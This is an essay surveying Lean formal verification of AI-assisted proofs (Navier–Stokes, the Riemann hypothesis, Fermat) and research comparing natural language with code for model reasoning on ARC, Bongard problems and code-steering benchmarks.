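OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, followed a similar order. It found that some solutions "blow up", or become infinite, in finite time. According to OpenAI's figures, cited in noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, a group of around 10,000 agents reached this result after roughly 88 hours, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to formalize and verify it. The agents could run code, so they may have used Lean during the search,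 but the full formal proof was a separate stage.

Mathematicians who work with AI also use Lean as a final check. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) describes a readable proof of blowup for the related Euler equations. Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu wrote the proof with heavy AI assistance, and it has a Lean version. According to Computational Complexity (2026), Buckmaster held back another result in September because its Lean verification wasn't finished.

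The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers, and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November 2026. Alpöge released the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean, but Maier reports that he and Claude had also drafted a prose version of more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge describes the key idea in ordinary mathematical terms, as an imitation of a known method for a simpler version of the problem. It is unclear how much of the search took place in Lean. There are only about 68 lines of Lean for each page of prose, so the proof would have been long even without Lean.

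In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) expect the two stages to merge, with models writing formal proofs as they work and using Lean to discard bad steps early. Lean would then be part of the reasoning, as Python already is when a model runs code partway through a problem.

### Proving the wrong theorem

A checker can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Buzzard's example is a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is at least 3. The faulty version amounts to this:

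```lean
∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The statement looks right, but in Lean `ℕ` includes zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes it false. Lean accepts it as well-formed but would never accept a proof of it, so anyone who tried to prove it would eventually notice the mistake.

The same slip is more dangerous in the other direction. Suppose someone asked a model for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and wrote the request as

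```lean
∃ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n ∧ x^n + y^n = z^n
```

The model could answer with three zeros, and Lean would accept the proof. Lean would also accept a proof that 467 of the integers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5, because that is true. The mistranslations to worry about are therefore those that turn the intended theorem into an easier true statement.

Reading the formal statement is often much less work than reading the proof. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, points out that a reader checking OpenAI's ten August results has twelve formal statements to check instead of 249 pages. But a statement is only as reliable as the definitions it uses. Mathlib still lacks some of the definitions needed to state the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, and Buzzard describes a formal statement of it that relies on over 10,000 lines of additional code.

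The classification of finite simple groups, which the startup Axiom Math has formalized, raises the same problem. The definitions that matter take up around 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He thinks by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable for a theorem mathematicians already believed, since a wrong definition would probably have made the proof fail. For a new result, a successful proof would be much less reassuring.

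The Riemann hypothesis was easier in this respect, because Mathlib already contained a statement of it that experts had vetted. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools found the theorem in Alpöge's code identical to Mathlib's. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers accepted the proof.

### When the two proofs differ

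Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, raise a different objection, that a successful Lean check may give no confidence in the original prose proof because the translation may have changed the argument. In their main example, Navier–Stokes, they show that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its prose proof. They also prove that guaranteeing a faithful translation is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no computer can solve in general. That rules out a method that always works, but it doesn't show how often translation fails in practice.

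Avigad and colleagues have little doubt that the Navier–Stokes result is correct, although they call the prose proof mostly incomprehensible. If the formal statement expresses the theorem correctly and Lean's kernel accepts the proof, the theorem is true even if the prose argues something else. But a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the prose can't rely on Lean for that step unless the formal proof contains it too. Avigad and colleagues say that many of the prose and formal versions in OpenAI's October release differ in subtle or significant ways.

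In 2022, Yuhuai Wu and colleagues had Codex translate the statements of competition problems, without proofs, into the language of Isabelle, another proof assistant. Only 25.3 percent of the translations were perfect. The 13 percent of OpenAI's theorems with incomplete Lean code isn't a comparable error rate, because that code may correctly state a smaller result.

Translation has clearly improved since then, and much of the change is recent. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes an error-filled paper from May 2026 in which Meta claimed to formalize 26 textbooks. But in September, experts accepted Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and they have since been satisfied with Axiom's work.

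### What a formal proof costs

Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and by November they could do it in 30 hours, about nine times as fast. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that the cost of formal proof has fallen by a factor of roughly 10,000. Its author now has AI write formal proofs just to check a blog post, which would once have cost a week's salary. Taylor has published instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model verify their own papers.

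Formal proofs can also be hard to compile. The Fermat proof runs to 13 million lines, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory trying to compile it, so Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Code written only to pass the checker may also be of little use to anyone else. When the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize results on packing spheres in higher dimensions, the mathematicians already working on the project found it easier to throw the code away than to clean it up, though they still used AI to write the replacement.

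Formalization is most useful when a theorem is in doubt. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The proof had problems that Helfgott believed he had fixed, and it grew to more than 500 pages. A formal verification resolved the doubt in November 2026. For established theorems, the benefit is smaller. While formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers. Experts reading the prose had missed these errors, but all were minor and correctable, and the theorems still held.

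Models can also look for errors in prose directly. On the day Alpöge released the Lean proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that within about eight hours several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. That was much faster than formalizing 940 pages would have been, but if the models had found nothing, the proof could still have been wrong.

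Even a correct formal proof may explain very little. Tao ranked the three results announced that day by how well people had "digested" them, and put the Lean-only proof last. According to Maier, nobody, not even Alpöge, can yet explain it from beginning to end, and Alpöge expects others to simplify it greatly.

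## When is natural language the better medium, and can a model tell?

A formal theorem can be exact because mathematicians have already defined its terms. Most everyday concepts have no such definition. Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, discuss a puzzle in which six drawings show elongated shapes and six show compact ones. People see the difference at a glance, and a model can state it in two words, but a program needs something to measure and a cut-off. One possible measure is circularity:

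4π × area / perimeter²

This is 1 for a circle, 0.79 for a square and 0.44 for a rectangle five times as long as it is wide, so a cut-off of 0.6 separates the rectangle from the other two. But the word "elongated" gives no reason to choose 0.6 over 0.5, and a regular five-pointed star scores about 0.27, which would make it more elongated than the rectangle. Dividing length by width gives the right answer for the star but fails on a coiled snake, because the coil is about as wide as it is long.

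The case for natural language rests largely on concepts that no one has yet made exact. A prose rule that uses such a concept can still be useful, because whoever applies it fills in what the words leave open. The drawback is that a person or a model has to apply the rule, and models make execution mistakes that Python doesn't.

### Evolving Python, then English

François Chollet proposed the ARC puzzles in 2019 to test how well a system learns new rules, and people have since tried to solve them with both natural language and code. Each puzzle usually gives two to five pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, involving ideas such as symmetry, gravity and counting.

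In December 2024, Jeremy Berman took first place on a public leaderboard for the original set, ARC-AGI-1, with 53.6 percent. As Berman explains in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, the system had a Claude model write Python functions instead of grids because functions, unlike guessed grids, can be tested on the example pairs. It ranked the functions by how many example grids they got completely right, and then by how many individual cells. The best ones went into new prompts, from which the model wrote improved versions, up to 500 functions per puzzle. Some prompts pooled several functions, including at least one for each example that any function had solved. Otherwise, if 30 functions solved the first two examples and only one solved the third, keeping just the top ten would discard the one that solved the third.

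In 2025, Berman kept the evolutionary search but replaced the functions with English instructions. The rules in ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, seemed to need judgements about context that would make for "unwieldy, brittle code", according to Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*. The new system used Grok-4, a reasoning model from xAI, and worked as follows:

1. Grok-4 writes 30 instructions for turning the input grids into the output grids.
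2. Other copies of Grok-4 apply each instruction to the example inputs, and the system scores the resulting grids against the right ones.
3. If no instruction gets every example right, the model revises each of the five best, with its wrong cells marked.
4. If that fails too, the model sees the five best together and writes five new ones that combine their strengths.

This system scored 79.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2, where the previous best was 25 percent. It never needed more than 40 instructions for a puzzle.

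The score of a Python function depends only on the function, because Python applies it the same way every time, but the score of an English instruction also depends on the model that applies it. If a model applies a correct instruction successfully to 90 percent of grids, the chance of a perfect score on three examples is 0.9³, or 73 percent. If it succeeds on only 60 percent, the chance is 22 percent, and the search will usually reject the correct instruction. This may be why searching over English instructions came later. Trelis says in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* that the approach was not possible with models weaker than Grok-4.

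### The same model in both media

The rise from 53.6 to 79.6 percent can't be credited to English, because the model changed as well. A better comparison is with Eric Pang's system, which also used Grok-4 but evolved Python programs. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the benchmark, describes the two systems as the same kind of loop in different languages. Kellogg (2025) gives the scores for Pang's system and for Grok-4 alone.

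| System | Language of the rules | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berman 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Python | 53.6% | not given | not given |
| Grok-4 alone | No separate rule | 66.7% | 16.0% | $1.01 |
| Pang, Grok-4 | Python | 77.1% | 26.0% | $2.56 |
| Berman 2025, Grok-4 | English | 79.6% | 29.4% | $8.42 |

Grok-4 alone beat Berman's first system by 13 points, so the new model accounts for at least half of the rise. With the same model, English is ahead by 2.5 points on the first set and 3.4 on the second. On a test set of 120 puzzles, 3.4 points is about four puzzles, which could easily be luck. English also cost more than three times as much.

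Pang's result doesn't fit well with Berman's reason for abandoning Python. On moving to ARC-AGI-2, Pang's Python system lost 51 points and Berman's English one lost 50. If code were especially bad at the harder rules, Pang's system should have lost much more than Berman's.

However, the two systems differ in more than language. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, Pang's system kept a library of 538 programs built from 1,000 training puzzles. Reusing them cut model calls per puzzle from 36 to 10, which probably explains much of the difference in cost. A system could also store English instructions, but programs are better suited to reuse because one can call another without any risk of misinterpretation.

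### An English rule before the Python

A system can also express the same rule in both media. In *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026), the AI company Imbue describes a loop in which the model explains the rule in English and then writes it as a Python function. Python runs the function, and the next prompt shows the model its score and the cells it got wrong. Imbue suspects that English brings the model closer to the way people describe what they see.

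| Model | Alone | With the loop | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | $2.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | $2.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | $8.71 |

These scores are for ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles, so they aren't comparable with Berman's and Pang's scores, and models may have seen similar puzzles in training. ARC Prize noticed a Gemini model using the benchmark's colour code correctly when the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The gains come from the whole loop, including repeated attempts and feedback, and Imbue doesn't report how much the English step adds.

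Imbue tried evolving English rules without Python. This brought no significant improvement and cost much more, because a model had to apply every rule to every grid. Imbue gives no figures, but the result agrees with the comparison between Berman and Pang.

One of Imbue's examples shows how an exact rule can fail. In all three example pairs, a red line divides the grid and a pattern to its left determines the output. In one test grid, the line is yellow and doesn't reach all the way across, and in another, it is green and the pattern is on its right. A program that searches for red cells gets every example right but fails the test. The English phrase "the dividing line" covers all of these cases, and a model that applies it doesn't need to consider the colour.

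Running the code can't separate programs that all fit the examples, so Imbue adds a looser kind of judgement to the scoring. How well a program fits the examples counts for 90 percent of its score. A reasoning model's opinion on whether the program will carry over to the test grids counts for 7 percent, and the other 3 percent rewards short programs with few fixed numbers and colours. These two smaller parts mostly decide between programs that already fit the examples.

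### Where the benchmark stands now

Models now solve nearly all of these puzzles without such a system around them. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.5 and 93.8 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the 2026 competition, where entries have to run offline. The top score was 91.25 percent, up from 24.03 percent a year earlier. Whether Python or English works better on these puzzles is therefore mostly of historical interest.

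Code has become prominent again on ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with small games. The player gets no rules or stated goal and has to discover both by acting. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, have a model write its theory of each game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 percent on the public games by itself and 95.35 percent with this system. The second score is somewhat inflated because they replayed low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. The system also changes how the model stores and revises its observations, so the whole gain can't be attributed to writing the theory in code.

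A program does have a clear advantage here, because the model can run it to see where a series of moves would lead without making them. With a theory in English, the model would have to simulate each move itself. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to a system in which a small open model also plays by writing and running Python.

A model can also use symbolic notes that are neither natural language nor code. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces ARC Prize's description of such notes, which the model made about the games. Its notes on one game included "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", which records the level and the orientation of a part called the hub. These notes are as compact as code, but no interpreter could run them, so the model has to execute them itself.

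### Solving a puzzle without writing a rule

A solver can also produce the answer grid directly, without stating the rule. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared this with program search on ARC-AGI-1 in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*. They trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same synthetic puzzles. One wrote Python functions, and the system kept those that reproduced all the example pairs. The other was given the examples and the test input and wrote the output grid cell by cell.

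The table gives the percentage of 400 public puzzles that each method solved within two tries. The combined system uses a program if it finds one that fits the examples, and direct prediction otherwise.

| Training puzzles | Program search | Direct prediction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, with descriptions by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| 100,000, with descriptions by GPT-4 | 18.8% | 15.3% | 26.5% |
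| 400,000 from mixed sources, plus further improvements | 38.0% | 43.0% | 56.8% |

In the first row, one method failed on most of the puzzles that the other solved. This could happen by chance with any two networks, so Li and colleagues trained many copies of each kind from different random starting points. Copies of the same kind tended to solve the same puzzles, while the two kinds continued to differ. At the largest scale, the percentages correspond to 152 puzzles for programs, 172 for direct prediction and 227 for the combination. The two methods therefore have at most 97 solved puzzles in common, so at least 55 were solved only by programs and at least 75 only by direct prediction.

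On a separate set that sorts puzzles by concept, programs were best at counting. Direct prediction was better at perceptual questions, such as whether a shape is more horizontal than vertical. This resembles the problem with "elongated", but with direct prediction the model writes no reasoning at all. The result therefore shows that a program can be a poor way to reach an answer, but it doesn't show that an English rule would be better.

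It also doesn't show that these puzzles are impossible to program. Python programs generated every puzzle in the main training data, including the perceptual ones that direct prediction learned from. The difficulty is finding the right program. When program search was limited to a few hundred programs per puzzle instead of 20,000, it solved 14 percent of the public puzzles. Direct prediction, also scaled down, solved 32 percent.

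English was also used to make the training data. To make a new puzzle, a model first described it in words, and GPT-4o-mini then wrote the program. The only difference between the first two rows of the table is that GPT-4, a stronger model, wrote the descriptions for the second. GPT-4o-mini wrote the code for both. The better descriptions improved program search by nearly eight points and direct prediction by less than two.

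### Prose and programs on Bongard problems

The puzzle about elongated shapes comes from a set that Mikhail Bongard published in 1970. Each problem has six images that fit a concept and six that don't, and the solver has to say in words what separates them. Langenfeld and colleagues first tested whether a model could apply a given rule. They gave it the correct rule in English and ten labelled images, then asked it to classify the remaining two. They repeated this until every pair of images had been left out once.

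In the prose condition, the model reasoned step by step about the images. In the program condition, it wrote ten Python programs and could leave numbers unset, such as the cut-off for circularity. It gave a plausible range for each, and a search procedure tried 15 settings to find the one that classified the labelled images best. The system then took a majority vote among the best programs. In the combined condition, the system used programs that classified at least nine of the ten labelled images correctly, and used prose if no program did.

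| Model and type of problem | Prose | Programs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all problems | 83.5% | 82.1% | 86.5% |
| Concepts | 90.4% | 85.8% | 91.9% |
| Numbers | 87.8% | 75.6% | 83.3% |
| Sameness | 84.5% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Size | 97.2% | 93.1% | 95.8% |
| Spatial relations | 74.4% | 79.2% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o, all problems | 77.5% | 72.7% | 79.0% |

With Claude, prose and programs perform nearly equally well overall but are good at different things. Programs lead on spatial relations, which are easy to express as geometry, and prose leads on concepts. The number problems look like an exception, since programs were good at counting on ARC. Langenfeld and colleagues attribute this to the images, many of which have to be split into parts in a different way each time. A program can count reliably only after the objects have been identified, which is much easier on ARC because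 the program receives each grid as a table of colours.

The pattern doesn't hold for GPT-4o, which did worse with programs in all five categories, including spatial relations. On the sameness problems, its combined system scored 70.2 percent, below the 82.1 for prose and 81.0 for programs. Langenfeld and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to GPT-4o's weaker programming. The prompts also gave the models a worked program for a similar Bongard problem, so the models had some help with writing programs.

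In the second test, the model had to find the rule itself. It proposed 12 rules in English, and the combined system checked each against the images. This raised the number of solved problems from 44 to 51 out of 99 for Claude, and from 24 to 31 for GPT-4o. The average person in an earlier study solved 47. The model can easily propose many loose rules in English, and the programs make some of them exact enough to test.

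The programs are also faithful in Lyu and colleagues' sense. If a model's stated goal is to separate spirals from other shapes but its program measures something else, readers can see the mismatch.

### Forcing a model to write code

If each medium suits different problems, a model needs some way to choose. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024) studied this choice in *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, using six models and 14 tasks in mathematics, logic, planning and symbol manipulation. (This is not the Chen who wrote *Program of Thoughts*.) They included only tasks that a program can solve in principle, which should favour code. The models are now old, but the experiment is unusually broad.

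The table gives some results for GPT-4o. In the last column, the model had OpenAI's Code Interpreter and could decide whether to use it.

| Task | Always prose | Always code | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying large numbers | 38% | 100% | 84% |
| Questions about letters in words | 71% | 100% | 89% |
| Planning a robot's path | 44% | 71% | 54% |
| Working out dates | 88% | 64% | 76% |
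| Assigning robots to lift boxes | 57% | 30% | 50% |
| Game of 24 | 23% | 5% | 18% |

Prose did better on nine of the 14 tasks and code on five, but code's overall average was still slightly higher because it led by huge margins on some tasks. Code had the higher average for each of the six models. Its lead was under three points for all but o1-preview, an early reasoning model that did much better with code on the five tasks it attempted.

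Some of code's failures are predictable. The box-lifting task needs a program that handles weights, robots and timing together, and one of the programs never finished, while a rough answer in prose was at least partly right. The failure on the Game of 24 is more surprising, because a short program can try every arithmetic combination of the given numbers to find one that makes 24. GPT-4o scored 5 percent when the prompt demanded code, but 88 percent with a different prompt, borrowed from a system called AutoGen, that encouraged code.

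The difference came from what the programs did. Given the numbers 1, 4, 6 and 12 in one example, GPT-3.5 wrote a loop that tried them in every order with every operation. GPT-4o-mini wrote a program that evaluated a single guess, (6 × 4) − (12 − 1), which is 13. It then tried (12 − 6) × 4 + 1, which is 25, although multiplying by 1 instead of adding it gives 24. GPT-4o-mini was reasoning in prose and using Python as a calculator. Stein and colleagues' hard-coded programs have the same fault. Telling a model to "use code" controls the notation of its trace but not its method.

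### Too much confidence in prose

Chen and colleagues also studied when models with the Code Interpreter used it. On multiplication, GPT-4o answered easy questions in prose and wrote code for very large numbers, and it got both right. Its errors came on mid-sized numbers, which were too long to multiply reliably without code but not long enough to prompt it to write any. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 turned to code sooner and made no errors.

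On the Game of 24, GPT-4o used prose for every question and scored 18 percent, while GPT-4o-mini mostly wrote code and scored 62 percent. Chen and colleagues call this inverse scaling, since the smaller model does better, and attribute it to the larger model's overconfidence. That description is reasonable, but they inferred the overconfidence from the models' choices rather than measuring it. OpenAI may also have trained the two models differently in when to call the code tool.

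Chen and colleagues tested whether models could choose between prose and code by rating their own chances of success with each. The model scored both media, then answered in the one with the higher score. Another method had the model answer in both media and then combine the two answers. To compare methods across tasks, they divided each method's result by the best result any method achieved with the same model on the same task, then averaged these ratios.

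| Model | Always prose | Always code | Chooses by own rating | Answers in both and combines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.9 | 80.3 | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.9 | 77.4 | 76.5 | 85.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.3 | 68.1 | 59.2 | 63.9 |
| o1-preview | 81.9 | 93.3 | 75.2 | 90.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 72.0 | 74.7 | 69.4 | 76.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68.0 | 69.2 | 49.0 | 73.6 |
| Average | 73.9 | 77.2 | 69.4 | 79.5 |

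On average, choosing the medium by rating worked worse than always using prose or always using code. But GPT-4o did clearly better when it chose by rating than when it used either medium alone, so its ratings must have carried some information.

The other models scored lower than poor judgement alone would suggest. Choosing at random should score between always using prose and always using code, but four of the six models scored below both. Either they picked the wrong medium more often than random choice would, or having to rate the two options made their answers worse. For o1-preview, the second explanation seems at least partly right. On the box-lifting task it scored 56 percent in prose and 86 percent in code, but only 38 percent when it rated the two methods first and then used one of them.

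Of the four methods in the table, answering in both prose and code worked best for four of the six models, but it needs two complete answers and a third call to combine them. It didn't help GPT-3.5, which was bad at telling which answer was better, or o1-preview, which was so much stronger in code that adding the prose answers mostly hurt.

When Chen and colleagues ran the programs and returned the results, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did better on a second attempt with methods that relied on code. The same models' answers got worse on reconsideration when the methods relied on prose. An interpreter's output gives a model a reason to change a particular answer, while rereading a paragraph often doesn't.

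### Do strict formats harm reasoning?

A strict output format may also explain why GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about dates was 88 percent in prose but only 64 percent in code. Chen and colleagues suggest that such a format limits what a model can write and so damages its reasoning. They cite *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), in which Tam and colleagues had models answer questions in formats such as JSON, a standard way of writing structured data. Accuracy on reasoning tasks fell, and stricter formats generally did more damage. On classification tasks, where the model only has to pick a label, a strict format sometimes helped.

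Part of this effect is due more to the order of the JSON fields than to JSON itself. When software forced GPT-3.5 to write JSON on one of the tasks, the model put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it committed to an answer before writing any steps. Wei and colleagues had already found that reasoning after the answer brings no benefit.

The company .txt, which develops software for constraining a model's output, replied in *Say What You Mean* (2024) that the prompts for the strict and free formats were not comparable. When it repeated three of the reasoning tasks with matched prompts and a small Llama model, the constrained answers did slightly better on all three. The company has an obvious interest in this result, and a test on one small model can't settle the matter, but its objection to the prompts is good.

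*CRANE* (2025) partly reconciles the two sides. It proves that a grammar that allows only a valid final answer limits what a model can compute, for the same reason that answering without intermediate steps does. Its method lets the model reason freely and applies the grammar only to the parts that must be exact. On math and logic problems, this method beat both fully constrained and fully free output by up to ten percentage points.

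A Python program is a much looser format than a JSON field, since it has room for intermediate values and comments, so the dispute over formats doesn't transfer directly to code. Chen and colleagues ran a partial test in which the model reasoned in prose before writing the program. On the date questions, this raised GPT-4o's score from 64 to 72 percent and GPT-4o-mini's from 57 to 70. Lack of room for prose seems to explain some of the loss, but both models still did about 15 points better when they both reasoned and answered in prose. The rest may come from errors in translating the question into code, such as turning "a week from tomorrow" into the wrong number of days.

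### Training a model to choose

Models chose poorly between prose and code when they were only prompted, so researchers next trained a model to guide the choice. *CodeSteer* (2025), from much the same group as Chen and colleagues, uses a small fine-tuned Llama model to direct a larger one. The small model recommends prose or code, reviews the larger model's attempt, and can prompt it to try again in either medium. A separate checker estimates how much computation a program contains, in order to catch prose reasoning that has merely been written as code. On 37 symbolic tasks, nine of which were new to the small model, this system raised GPT-4o's average score from 53.3 to 86.4. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, scored 82.7 without such help.

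*R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) does without the second model. It trains Qwen2.5 models to switch between prose and code within one answer, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. On 37 tasks that were not in the training set, the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, improved from 44.1 to 72.4 percent, compared with 58.6 percent for GPT-4o in prose and 70.9 percent for GPT-4o with the Code Interpreter. The trained model also began writing code to check its own answers, and a model that checks its prose this way doesn't have to choose the right medium at the start.

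These gains come from both better choices of medium and better programs, and the two are hard to separate because the tasks are mostly puzzles, calculations and planning problems, which usually suit code. A model could improve a great deal on them by learning to write real programs nearly every time, but that habit would fail on the sarcastic remarks and odd shapes that favour prose. Stein and colleagues tested their switch on a more balanced mix of tasks, and it often chose the wrong medium.

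The choice of medium also matters less once a model can solve most problems in either one. MiniMax-M2.7, for instance, often used no code on competition problems and still solved nearly all of AIME 2025. When a problem is easy in both media, choosing the worse one wastes some tokens but rarely leads to a wrong answer.
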